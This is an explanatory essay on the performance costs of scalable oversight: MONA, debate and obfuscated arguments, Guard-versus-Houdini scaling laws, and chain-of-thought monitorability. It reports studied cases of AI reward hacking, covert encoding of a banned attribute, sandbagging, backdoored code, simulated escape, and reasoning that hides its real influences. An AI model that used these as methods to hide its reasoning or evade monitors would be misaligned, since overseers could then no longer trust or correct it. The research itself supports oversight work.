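A reward for every step does not by itself keep a model to steps that people understand. Ordinary reinforcement learning also credits each step with the rewards that come later, so a model can learn to make an early move whose only purpose is to make a later reward easy to get. At Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove that incentive. Let rᵢ be the reward for step i out of T, leaving aside any discount for later rewards. The two methods choose step i to maximize

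ordinary reinforcement learning: rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T

MONA: rᵢ + aᵢ

Here aᵢ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how useful the step will be later, made without seeing what happens. The model can still carry out long plans, but only because each step looks sensible to the overseer in advance.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests but no extra reward for thorough ones. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write trivial tests that poor code could pass. When trained with MONA on the same rewards, it achieved a lower measured reward but wrote better code, as judged by a separate set of good tests.

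In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then decided on it from the summary alone. It was penalised for mentioning the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that cash flow pointed to the right decision 70% of the time and nationality always did. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to encode the nationality covertly in its summary, for instance by describing the same finances more negatively, and it scored higher than an honest model could. MONA reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality. Given how the data were built, this could lower measured accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, but all of the lost accuracy would have come from information the model was not supposed to use.

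The penalty therefore depends on which score defines performance. If performance is defined as measured reward, no amount of computation would let an honest system match one that hides the nationality, so the compute ratio would be infinite. In the programming task, MONA wrote better code but received less reward. When the reward is unreliable, using it to compare methods can show a large penalty for a method that does the job better.

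When the reward is reliable, MONA can keep a system from learning good strategies. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn under MONA, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. They don't recommend the method for current systems, because developers can usually still detect and correct reward hacking in them.

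Overseers can recover some of the lost performance by consulting a stronger predictor or by basing approval more on actual results. But relying on results brings back the original problem. In the loan task, the model learned to hide nationality again when approval came from having a fixed copy of the model finish the job and scoring that copy's decision. Automatic step labels based on finished solutions have the same weakness.

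Both language-model experiments used a single model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, so they cannot show how the results change with scale. In a toy grid world, the researchers varied how many future steps the training took into account. Including more steps tended to improve performance but made reward hacking more likely. The less accurate the approval was, the more steps the training had to include to perform well.

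How MONA's cost changes with scale depends largely on step size. Farquhar and colleagues advise using the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately, which is *s* in the earlier argument about what a person can judge at once. They expect that the need for short steps may severely constrain systems far more capable than people, but they can't yet estimate how short the steps would have to be.

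## Judging a large output through its parts

An overseer with help may be able to judge larger steps, as iterated amplification assumes. In several experiments that come close to testing this, people or weaker models judge a large piece of work after seeing only parts of it, or with another model's comments. Scale here means the capability of the overseer or of the model under oversight, measured by size, training loss or a rating.

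When a model becomes more capable than its overseer, either oversight quality or capability can fall. If developers keep using whatever the model produces, capability stays the same but the overseer misses more mistakes. If they insist on the original standard of checking, they have to reject good work that the overseer can't confirm, so capability falls. Only the loss of capability is the competitiveness penalty. Most of the experiments measure oversight quality, so their results don't translate directly into a compute ratio T.

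### Summarising books from summaries

At OpenAI, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, tried decomposition on whole novels:

1. A fixed algorithm cuts the book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens each.
2. A model summarises each passage, with its summaries of earlier passages as context.
3. The algorithm joins 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the model summarises the result.
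4. The joining continues until one summary covers the book, usually after three rounds.

People trained the model by writing example summaries and by choosing between pairs of summaries the model wrote. They judged each summary only against the text it was made from, so nobody had to read the whole book. Higher up the tree, that text was a set of other summaries. Reading a book took over 12 hours on average and summarizing it took another hour, which together is more than 50 times as long as a single task in the tree. In the time people spent on 100,000 examples and comparisons, they could have summarized at most 2,000 whole books.

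For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote summaries, and rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. The best model with 175 billion parameters scored 6 on over 5% of its summaries and 5 on over 15%, but its average was far below that of the human summaries. Reinforcement learning on people's choices produced better summaries than simple imitation, and the gain was larger at 175 billion parameters than at 6 billion.

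Combining the parts caused many of the problems. Whole-book summaries scored lower than the summaries at any single level because mistakes from every level accumulated. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance. The model, working without the rest of the chapter, reported a marriage proposal. A resentment that builds through many small details could disappear if no single detail was important enough for a chapter summary. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* did not mention his presidency.

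More training at the upper levels did not solve this. A model trained only on the first group of passages and their joint summary did about as well as one trained on the whole tree, and the last 175-billion-parameter model trained on the whole tree did worse than the one before it. That could be an early sign that performance had reached a limit, but Wu and colleagues could not rule out a bug or chance.

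They also did not train an end-to-end system for comparison. Their models could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, far less than a book, so the experiment gives no value for T. Many current models can read a whole novel at once, which removes the original reason for splitting it. Researchers still split longer texts, and *BookAsSumQA* (2025) uses the same cut-and-merge approach for books that exceed a model's limit.

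Ou and Lapata warn in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) that repeated merging can amplify a model's false statements. They gave Llama 3.1 models relevant passages from the original document during merging. On legal and narrative texts, this consistently beat both plain merging and asking the model directly for a summary. The result suggests that much of the damage comes from merging without access to the source, which a designer can fix, and less from splitting the document. But Llama 3.1 is well behind current models, and a direct request is a weaker baseline than a model trained end to end on whole books.

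### What a model can detect and what it can explain

An overseer who can't read everything might rely on a model to point out problems. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to write critiques of short summaries. People who saw these critiques found about 50% more flaws. When the writer of a summary had deliberately hidden a flaw, people found it 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. Larger models were also better at criticising their own answers, even though those answers were harder to fault.

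This help is limited to what the model can put into words. To measure the limit, Saunders and colleagues had each model write two answers and compared two ways of choosing between them:

- *Discrimination*: the model estimates how likely each answer is to contain a flaw, and the answer with the lower estimate wins.
- *Critique*: the model names a flaw in each answer, a person judges whether the flaw is real and how serious it is, and the answer with the less serious flaw wins.

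The critique gap is the quality of the answers chosen by discrimination minus the quality of those chosen by critique. A positive gap means the model can detect that an answer is bad without being able to show a person why.

On summaries, the gap was positive and roughly constant across five models of increasing capability. Among four artificial tasks, the gap was positive for a logic puzzle and negative for addition and reading comprehension. It may have shrunk with scale on most of these tasks and grown on reading comprehension.

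The gap matters for the penalty because end-to-end training can use a score without a reason. If a model's estimate of quality serves as the reward, everything the model has detected can improve the system. An overseer who accepts only flaws that someone can point out loses the rest of that information. If quality ratings behaved like the errors in the earlier example of an offset, a constant gap would also mean that T was rising, because in that example the difference in error shrank with scale while T stayed the same.

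They may not behave that way, and the gap may include knowledge that nobody should want to use. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model could recognise a summary's writer by style and know that this person tends to make mistakes. Ignoring that clue lowers the measured score without making the oversight worse. The critique method gets some extra help from the person who rejects false criticisms.

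One result comes closer to comparing computation. Large models, but not small ones, could improve an answer by revising it in response to a good critique. But for similar computation, writing several revisions without a critique and keeping the best seemed to work better. The data were noisy, but they suggest that T is above 1 for this use of critiques.

### Errors that nobody can locate

In a debate, two models defend opposing answers and split the dispute into smaller ones until the judge has only one narrow point to decide. The method depends on the honest debater steering the judge towards the mistake. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments with human debaters in which a dishonest debater could prevent this by building an obfuscated argument, where both sides know that the conclusion is false but neither can say which step is wrong.

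Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number too large for anyone to factor. A quick test proves that it has factors. A dishonest debater can still deny this by claiming that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but an opponent who could reliably identify a false one could also factor the number. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring a number is much harder than testing whether it has factors. But they could construct arguments of the same kind for every physics question they studied, and those were hard to distinguish from honest ones.

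If an argument has 1,000 necessary steps and one hidden error, a judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding the error. An honest argument of the same length also passes nearly every such inspection, so the judge can rarely tell the two apart. Barnes and Christiano conclude that overseers can trust an argument only if it is small relative to the computation available for training, or so robust that it fails only when many steps are wrong. They believe that many important decisions have no argument of either kind. Iterated amplification has the same limit, because it also asks people to trust a tree of answers that nobody has read in full.

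The problem is worst where an expert's concepts differ from a layperson's. The expert may reach a conclusion quickly, using ideas that a layperson would need hundreds of steps to verify. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* similarly argues that a calculation that is short for an AI can become too long to write out when every step must be one a person can judge. This increase in length is the ratio *b/s* from the argument about step size. Checking the full version makes T grow with that ratio, while checking only a sample keeps T down but lowers the quality of oversight.

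### Prover–estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the error. One model, Alice, splits a claim into q subclaims. The other, Bob, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches a question that a person can judge. If Alice named the direction of Bob's error correctly, she gains in proportion to its size.

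Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither model knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, where Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the error again in the next round, his estimate will be off by 0.01, so she gains almost nothing by hiding the error.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can hold a dishonest Alice to a low average reward without far more computation than Alice uses. An honest Alice can win too, but this half of the result needs two assumptions:

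- *Provability*: Alice can correctly answer every subquestion that the split produces.
- *Stability*: small doubts about the subclaims cause only a small doubt about the conclusion. If each subanswer has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρε.

A smaller ρ means a more stable argument. If two thirds of studies show that a drug works, a quarter of those studies would have to fail before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. A chain of q steps that must all be correct has a ρ of q. With 100 such steps, each step can be 99% likely to be correct even when it is certain that one of them is wrong.

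If Alice can find only unstable arguments for a true answer, the protocol rejects the answer because it can't distinguish those arguments from obfuscated ones. It therefore protects oversight quality by giving up capability. How much depends on how many valuable conclusions have a stable argument, which the theorem doesn't establish. When Brown-Cohen and Irving presented the idea in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Beth Barnes praised the formal work but did not think it solved the original problem. Any protocol can avoid false conclusions by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but the difficulty is accepting the honest arguments that look the same.

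The guarantee can also be expensive. The bound on the number of calls to Alice's model is proportional to

q · 2^(3q) · n · d³ / η²,

where n is the length of the question, d is the number of rounds and η is the error allowed in the average reward. With ten subclaims, 2^(3q) is about a billion. An honest Alice's guaranteed reward is only 1/ρ^(d+1), and η has to be smaller than that to be useful, so unstable arguments and long debates raise the cost further. These are worst-case bounds, and training might need much less. For very stable arguments, the protocol can cost less than writing out everything a person would need to check. The July 2026 revision also changed the definition of stability to correct an error in the original main theorem.

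*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises two further doubts about using such methods for open-ended research. The subtasks would still require judgement, and existing protocols cannot recombine uncertain answers that depend on one another. Five experiments may each seem to support a conclusion, but if they all used the same faulty instrument, together they provide little more evidence than one would. Bob's joint estimate of the subclaims' truth could represent this dependence, but covering every combination of answers produces the factor 2^(3q).

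### Oversight across a capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as models on either side improve. They set up games between a Guard, which oversees, and a Houdini, which tries to defeat the oversight. From the results they gave every model two Elo ratings, the kind used in chess, one for each role. If the ratings are E_G and E_H, then

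chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

They compared these ratings with the models' general ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers. They described the relationship in three phases. A model's rating in the game stays flat while the model is too weak to play, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and levels off when there is nothing left to learn. All three phases appeared in a simple counting game.

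| Game | The Guard's job | Role that gains more from general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group discussion | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the correct side after three rounds | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a malicious change to a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | Guard | 9.4% |

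The success rates are for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Engels and colleagues used the number of steps that maximized this product, and the estimates still fell as the gap widened. The figure for debate is much higher than the others, but a judge guessing at random would score 50%.

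These estimates are extrapolations, since the weakest and strongest models were only 274 points apart and the fitted lines are extended to a gap of 400. Houdinis were also prompted to deceive, which may not resemble deception learned in training. In Backdoor Code, the steep rise for Houdinis came from stronger models writing more backdoors that worked, but those working backdoors were no harder to detect.

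The slopes matter more than the percentages for the question of scale. If the overseer stays the same and the other model improves, oversight gets harder or at best stays level. If both improve and the gap between them stays the same, oversight gets easier in any game where the Guard gains more from general ability than its opponent does, as happened in three of the four games. Iterated amplification depends on an overseer that improves in this way.

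The formula also shows how a loss of oversight quality becomes a loss of capability. If a developer requires the Guard to win 90% of the time, the Guard's rating must exceed the Houdini's by 400 · log₁₀(9), or about 382 points. For 99%, the gap must be about 798 points. The developer can't use any model too strong to meet this requirement, however good its work would be. The games don't measure useful work, so this lost capability can't be converted into a value for T.

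### Stronger judges and extra turns

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) varied the judge's strength more directly. In a test on programming problems, the debaters had 122 billion parameters and the judge had 35 billion. The researchers then gave the same transcripts to a judge with 122 billion. On a scale from 0 to 1 that balances performance on each kind of verdict, the larger judge scored 0.11 higher when a single model had argued its case and 0.14 higher when that model had given only an opening speech. With two opposing speakers, the scores changed by no more than 0.005.

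Debate therefore made the smaller judge about as good as the larger one at this task. This favours decomposition when the overseer is weak, since the judge needs less ability of its own. However, using the better judge did not improve debate's results further, so something else was limiting them, perhaps the quality of the arguments. The comparison covers only two judges and one size of debater, so it can't show whether debate would keep working as the gap in ability between debaters and judges grew.

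A protocol's assumptions can hide a weakness that grows with the capability gap between the judge and its advisers. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) assumes that the judge almost always accepts an answer on which two stronger advisers agree. Such a judge has little protection against mistakes that both advisers make, and models trained on similar data may share many mistakes.

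*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies training in which a judge's verdicts are the reward. Alice gives an answer, Bob criticises it and, in the longer version, Alice replies. A deliberately weakened judge's verdicts started out less reliable than the standard judge's and deteriorated at about the same rate, so weakening the judge seems to have lowered oversight quality by a roughly constant amount. Adding Alice's reply took more computation but recovered most of the accuracy lost by weakening the judge, bringing it close to what the standard judge achieved without the reply.

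## What it costs to keep a model's reasoning readable

A supervisor can read the chain of thought that a reasoning model writes before it answers, without anyone first designing a decomposition. The case for a shrinking penalty depends on models absorbing human ways of reasoning from text. If they do, training on outcomes should leave this reasoning readable, and keeping it readable should carry little penalty. Scale here means model size or the amount of reinforcement learning.

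Decomposition-based oversight requires more than readable reasoning, since it also requires judging the steps. High overhead for readability would therefore be a problem for decomposition, but low overhead would not show that the steps are also easy to judge.

### Reasoning in the reader's language

When DeepSeek trained its large reasoning model on results, the model began to mix Chinese and English in its reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a remedy, an extra reward for consistency:

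language reward = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning.

DeepSeek rewards a model for reasoning in the target language by adding the share of words in that language to the rest of the reward. If the target is English and 80 of 100 words are English, DeepSeek adds 0.8. It tested the effect by training a 7-billion-parameter model with and without this language reward. Mathematics performance stayed about the same, and coding performance was slightly lower with the language reward.

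The full-size models differ in much more than this reward, so comparing them doesn't give a cleaner figure. R1-Zero, which was trained without the reward, scored 75.8% on a graduate-level science test, while the finished R1 scored 71.5%. On the AIME mathematics competition, R1 scored slightly higher, at 79.8% to R1-Zero's 77.9%.

*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) traced language mixing to reinforcement learning that rewards results. A Qwen model without this training switched languages in 8.8% of mathematics problems posed in Chinese, while QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the same developer, did so in 77.4%. When Li and colleagues blocked every English word, QwQ's accuracy on the Chinese problems fell by 5.6 percentage points. Some switches were obviously useful. For example, "undefined" takes one token in English, while the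 Chinese equivalents take two and are more ambiguous. But blocking English improved accuracy on questions from the Chinese university entrance exam, so the model also switched when it shouldn't have.

English readers lose almost nothing when a model has to reason in their language, since QwQ-32B-Preview switched languages in only 0.6% of problems posed in English. Readers of other languages get less accurate answers. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, measured this effect at several model sizes. They posed questions in 11 languages to smaller models distilled from R1, and made each model begin its reasoning with a sentence in the user's language. In the 32-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of AIME answers with reasoning in the requested language from 46% to 98%, but made the answers less accurate.

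| Model size | AIME accuracy, ordinary prompt | AIME accuracy, user's language | Share of accuracy lost | Size of an unrestricted model with the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 4.8% | 2.7% | 44% | Below 1.5 billion |
| 7 billion | 17.4% | 8.3% | 52% | 2.3 billion |
| 14 billion | 27.2% | 14.4% | 47% | 4.9 billion |
| 32 billion | 25.5% | 17.0% | 33% | 6.7 billion |

Qi and colleagues conclude that larger models reduce the trade-off without removing it, and the share of accuracy lost is smallest at 32 billion parameters. But the loss is largest at that size when measured as in the last column, which interpolates between the unrestricted scores on a logarithmic scale of size. The restricted model performs like an unrestricted model a third of its size at 7 and 14 billion parameters, and a fifth of its size at 32 billion. Much of that change arises because the unrestricted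 32-billion-parameter model was no better than the 14-billion one, so the figures don't establish a trend in either direction.

Task difficulty had a clearer effect. On school arithmetic, the largest of these models scored 1.5 points higher when it reasoned in the user's language. In another family, Skywork-OR1, reasoning in the user's language lowered scores on the graduate-level science test by 3.2 points at 7 billion parameters and by 13.8 points at 32 billion.

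Two other experiments suggest that the cost depends on which languages a model has learned to reason in. *Think Natively* (2025) reports that removing a language reward made a 1.5-billion-parameter model more accurate, but the model then answered every question in English. In *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025), models that reasoned in English but kept key terms in Korean usually did better than models that used either language alone. More Korean training text might reduce such a cost. These restrictions don't limit the size of a reasoning step, so they are weak evidence about the cost of using steps that people can judge.

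### When solutions stop making sense

Reasoning can also become unreadable within a single language. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a GPT-4-family model on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, answered the same question in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate as training went on. The decline was greatest on questions the model could not reliably solve, where checking is most useful.

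A model may even stop writing out its reasoning. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a model that was being trained to predict which research ideas would succeed and, partway through the run, stopped writing any reasoning but still received the reward for using the right format. Runs that began with supervised training on examples of reasoning stayed coherent. Similarly, *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that supervised training made a model's reasoning more likely to contain concrete steps and explicit calculations.

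These cases refute the strong form of the prediction, that outcome training leaves reasoning readable whatever else developers do. Leading models nevertheless did well in a test by Google DeepMind. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) scored five reasoning models for legibility and coverage on difficult problems the models had solved correctly. Legibility measures whether the user could follow the reasoning, and coverage measures whether the reasoning contains every step the user would need to reach the answer.

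| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

Developers had helped make some of this reasoning readable. DeepSeek found its model's raw output "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read", and removed mixed languages and long paragraphs from the examples it used for further training. High readability scores for finished models therefore don't show how readable the reasoning would have been without that help.

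The scores also came from another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that reasoning can look coherent but skip steps that only a strong model could fill in. A strong judge might not notice the missing steps. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) tests readability more directly by cutting the reasoning off before the answer and having another model predict where it is going. If that model were weak, the test would show whether a reader less capable than the model that wrote the reasoning can use it.

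### The price of a checkable solution

Kirchner and colleagues tried to restore readability by rewarding it. Each round of their method has two stages:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. A larger model, the prover, learns to play two roles. In the helpful role, it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for *incorrect* solutions that convince the verifier.

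The next verifier learns from both kinds of solution, so it becomes harder to fool. By the end, people could check the helpful prover's solutions just as well as the original model's, and the prover was much more accurate than the original. But it scored about 60%, while the model trained only for correct answers scored about 80%, so the prover's error rate was about twice as high. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference in accuracy a legibility tax.

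The method worked only within a range of verifier sizes, and was stable when the verifier's training computation was between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's. With a verifier ten times smaller than the bottom of that range, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. A verifier as large as the prover allowed high accuracy but poor readability. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that badly chosen settings caused the problems at both extremes. If the lower limit is real, it matters for human oversight, because people's ability to check stays roughly fixed while models grow. Larger AI verifiers could keep the ratio within the range, but what they find readable might then become less like what people find readable.

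Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to remove the legibility tax by dividing the work between two models. The solver is trained only to get correct answers. The translator rewrites each solution so that a small verifier can check it, and loses reward if it changes the final answer. When the solver's answer is wrong, the translator gets more reward for a less convincing version. The solver scored 57.0% on school mathematics problems and the translated solutions scored 56.9%, whereas a prover trained with roughly Kirchner's method scored 22.3%.

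The loss of accuracy almost disappeared, but the system must now write each solution twice, which roughly doubles the computation spent on writing if the translation is as long as the original. Kim and Lee ran no tests with people, and their base model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, was old and weak. They also suggest that the prover may have lost some accuracy originally because it had no room to reason before writing its proof.

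A translator makes the solver's results easier to check, but not its method easier to see. The translator's reward depends on keeping the solver's answer, so it may justify a correct answer in a way unrelated to how the solver found it. That is enough for a mathematics problem, where a valid argument proves the answer, but much less useful for a business plan, where a supervisor may need to know whether the model chose a supplier on price or for some reason it left out.

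### What more training does to monitorability

For oversight, the practical test of reasoning is whether someone can use it to predict what a model will do. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) calls this monitorability and measures it with 13 evaluations in 24 environments, which fall into three groups:

- *Intervention*: researchers change something, such as adding a hint to a question, and a monitor has to detect that this caused the model's behaviour to change.
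- *Process*: a problem has only a few valid solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- *Outcome property*: the monitor has to predict a measurable feature of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task.

The main score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of other cases it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% of real cases and clears 90% of the others scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

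Most leading models were fairly easy to monitor, and reading their reasoning worked much better than watching only their actions and answers. One exception was a sycophancy test, where monitorability was very low. OpenAI also tracked monitorability during two of its largest reinforcement learning runs. It rose in the early steps and then changed little. This is the best evidence that large-scale outcome training can leave reasoning informative, although two runs can't show what would happen in a much longer one.

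In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that an apparent drop in monitorability late in one training run was an artefact. The drop had appeared on a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. They had sampled each problem 30 times with an intervention and 30 times without, and kept every problem where the intervention seemed to have an effect. By the later steps, the intervention had almost stopped affecting the model, so most of the apparent effects were noise and the monitor had nothing real to detect. Under a stricter rule, too few valid problems remained to report results after about step 600. The correction removes the evidence of a decline, but it doesn't show that monitorability held up on that test.

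Smaller experiments suggest that the early rise depends on the training data. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained models with 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters for 800 steps on different kinds of problems.

| Training data | Gain in the first 300 steps | Further change by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
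| Programming | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Monitorability did not reliably rise with reasoning ability, and harder problems again reduced it. A model trained on easy mathematics problems reached an average monitorability of 0.39, while one trained on hard problems reached only 0.21. Monitorability also fell as the logic puzzles in the tests got bigger. If it depends on difficulty in this way, scores on a fixed set of problems will overstate the monitorability of larger models, which find those problems easier.

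Xiong and colleagues found that the gains were associated with narrower, more predictable answers and more attention to the question, but not with answers that depended more on the reasoning. A model could score well by keeping close to the question, and its reasoning might be a plausible justification for an answer it reached another way.

Developers may be able to train for monitorability directly. When Xiong and colleagues added 600 steps of instruction-following training after the other kinds, the 4-billion-parameter model's best score rose from 0.54 to 0.64. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) reward the mutual information between reasoning and output, which is how much reading one reveals about the other. This restored most or all of the lost monitorability in three models with deliberately degraded reasoning, and improved it in models whose reasoning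 was intact. If a short extra stage is enough at every size, the cost will be small and fixed. It could grow with scale if larger models need proportionally more of this training.

### Larger models write down less of their thinking

A larger model performs more computation per token, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. To measure this effect, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied a hundredfold, then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. It ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared the models at settings where they performed equally well.

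At equal performance, a small model that reasoned for a long time was generally easier to monitor than a large one that reasoned briefly. A developer can therefore get more readable reasoning by choosing a smaller model and letting it think for longer. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for both the extra computation each time the model runs and the small loss of performance a developer accepts by switching.

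In this comparison, the compute ratio T depends on whether we count the computation for training or for use. The smaller model took less computation to train, so T for training is below 1. The larger model may use less computation to run because it writes fewer tokens, so T for use can be above 1. Which ratio matters more depends on how many questions the system has to answer.

OpenAI found that a small model reasoning for longer could replace a large one running at low effort. But when the large model also reasons for a long time, a smaller one may be unable to match it, however long it reasons. Using the smaller model then lowers performance as well as requiring more compute. Developers with the most capable model face this problem on the tasks for which they most need that model.

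These results are the most direct evidence that readability costs more as models grow. But they come from one training run per size, and the medium-sized model fit the trend poorly. The capability tests also resembled the training tasks.

More computation can also help the supervisor. Longer reasoning helped monitors more when they could see the model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions. OpenAI also asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint. Monitoring improved when monitors read the model's reasoning about these questions, especially if its original reasoning was short. Reading only the answers helped less. A developer can limit the extra computation by asking follow-up questions only in suspicious cases.

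### Reasoning that leaves out a cause

A common defence of monitoring is that a model can't hide its reasoning on a task that it can't solve without writing. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, show that this is too optimistic. They distinguish four levels of necessity, illustrated here with a medical diagnosis:

- *Level 0*: the model may be able to reach the diagnosis without written reasoning.
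- *Level 1*: it needs written reasoning for the diagnosis, but a fact such as the patient's age could influence the answer separately.
- *Level 2*: the influence of age works through the written reasoning, perhaps by shifting many steps slightly.
- *Level 3*: the model has to spend several forward passes in a row mainly on the patient's age.

To test for a hidden influence, Bürger and colleagues compared answers with and without a given fact. Suppose the model gives the right diagnosis with probability p₁ when it knows the patient's sex and p₀ when it does not. The share of correct answers that sex must have influenced is at least

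(p₁ − p₀) / p₁.

If p₁ is 50% and p₀ is 40%, this is one fifth, so a reader should find sex mentioned as a reason in at least a fifth of the correct answers. Bürger and colleagues counted written reasoning as necessary only if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without it.

On a difficult diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of such answers and another clinical fact influenced at least 24%, but the reasoning almost never mentioned either. A patient's sex can be medically relevant, but a supervisor could approve every written step without learning that it had affected the diagnosis. The same could happen with a fact that the model should ignore.

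Bürger and colleagues found failures at levels 0, 1 and 2 in models from two families. They expect reasoning to become monitorable at level 3 if the calculation takes enough passes. That would be reassuring about elaborate plots, which need a lot of deliberate thought, but less so about biases. And if a larger model can do in one pass what a smaller one did in ten, the same influence could drop from level 3 to a level where monitoring fails.

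### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

Developers could go further and let a model pass its internal vectors (long lists of numbers) from one reasoning step to the next without turning them into words. Emmons and colleagues list this method, called latent reasoning, among the changes that could end monitoring.

Reasoning in vectors instead of tokens lets each step carry more information. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits. A vector of 4,000 16-bit numbers has room for 64,000 bits, although a network would use only part of that. The main drawback is in training. A model learning from existing text can process all the words of a passage at once because they are already known, but it has to calculate its own vectors one after another. This adds to the difficulty Roger saw in developing a private language by trial and error.

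Scale has opposing effects on how much a model loses by reasoning in tokens instead of vectors. Larger models usually have wider vectors, so a token leaves out more of what the model has calculated. Going from 4,000 numbers to 16,000 would quadruple a vector's capacity, while a token would still carry at most about 17 bits. But a larger model also does more within each pass, so it may need to carry information forward less often. It has also learned more from human text, which makes words more useful to it.

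OpenAI's comparison of model sizes is consistent with larger models doing more reasoning inside each pass, but all of those models still reasoned in words between passes. The comparison therefore can't show whether the computation saved by replacing words with vectors would stay constant or grow with scale. A growing saving would be a serious problem for oversight, because each new generation of models would give developers a stronger reason to abandon readable reasoning.

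### Proofs from beyond human level

By late 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had been trying to prove for decades. If the penalty for keeping reasoning readable falls only until models surpass the people they learned from, it should rise on problems like these. But a mathematician can still check the written proofs line by line, which might suggest that human-sized steps are enough even for these problems.

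A readable proof does show that the *result* can be divided into steps that people can judge. Nobody could be sure of this beforehand, because every proof of a theorem might have been too long or strange for anyone to follow. In the earlier argument's terms, people could not find these proofs, but the steps in them are no larger than *s*, the largest step a person can judge.

A model's proof doesn't show that the model found the result by following those steps. Mathematicians also publish a tidy argument and leave out the false starts. A model may have tried thousands of approaches, in reasoning that nobody could follow, before writing a clean version. The readable version can even come from a different model, as with Kim and Lee's translator. Developers can also train for readability in the final text alone, as DeepSeek did when it rewarded its proof-writing model for arguments that a verifier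 accepted.

People are more likely to accept and discuss an AI's proof if they can understand it, so the known successes make AI proofs look more readable than they are. Formal proof checkers reduce this bias because they can confirm a proof that no person can follow. They also weaken the case for requiring human-sized steps in mathematics, since the check is enough to establish that the theorem is true.

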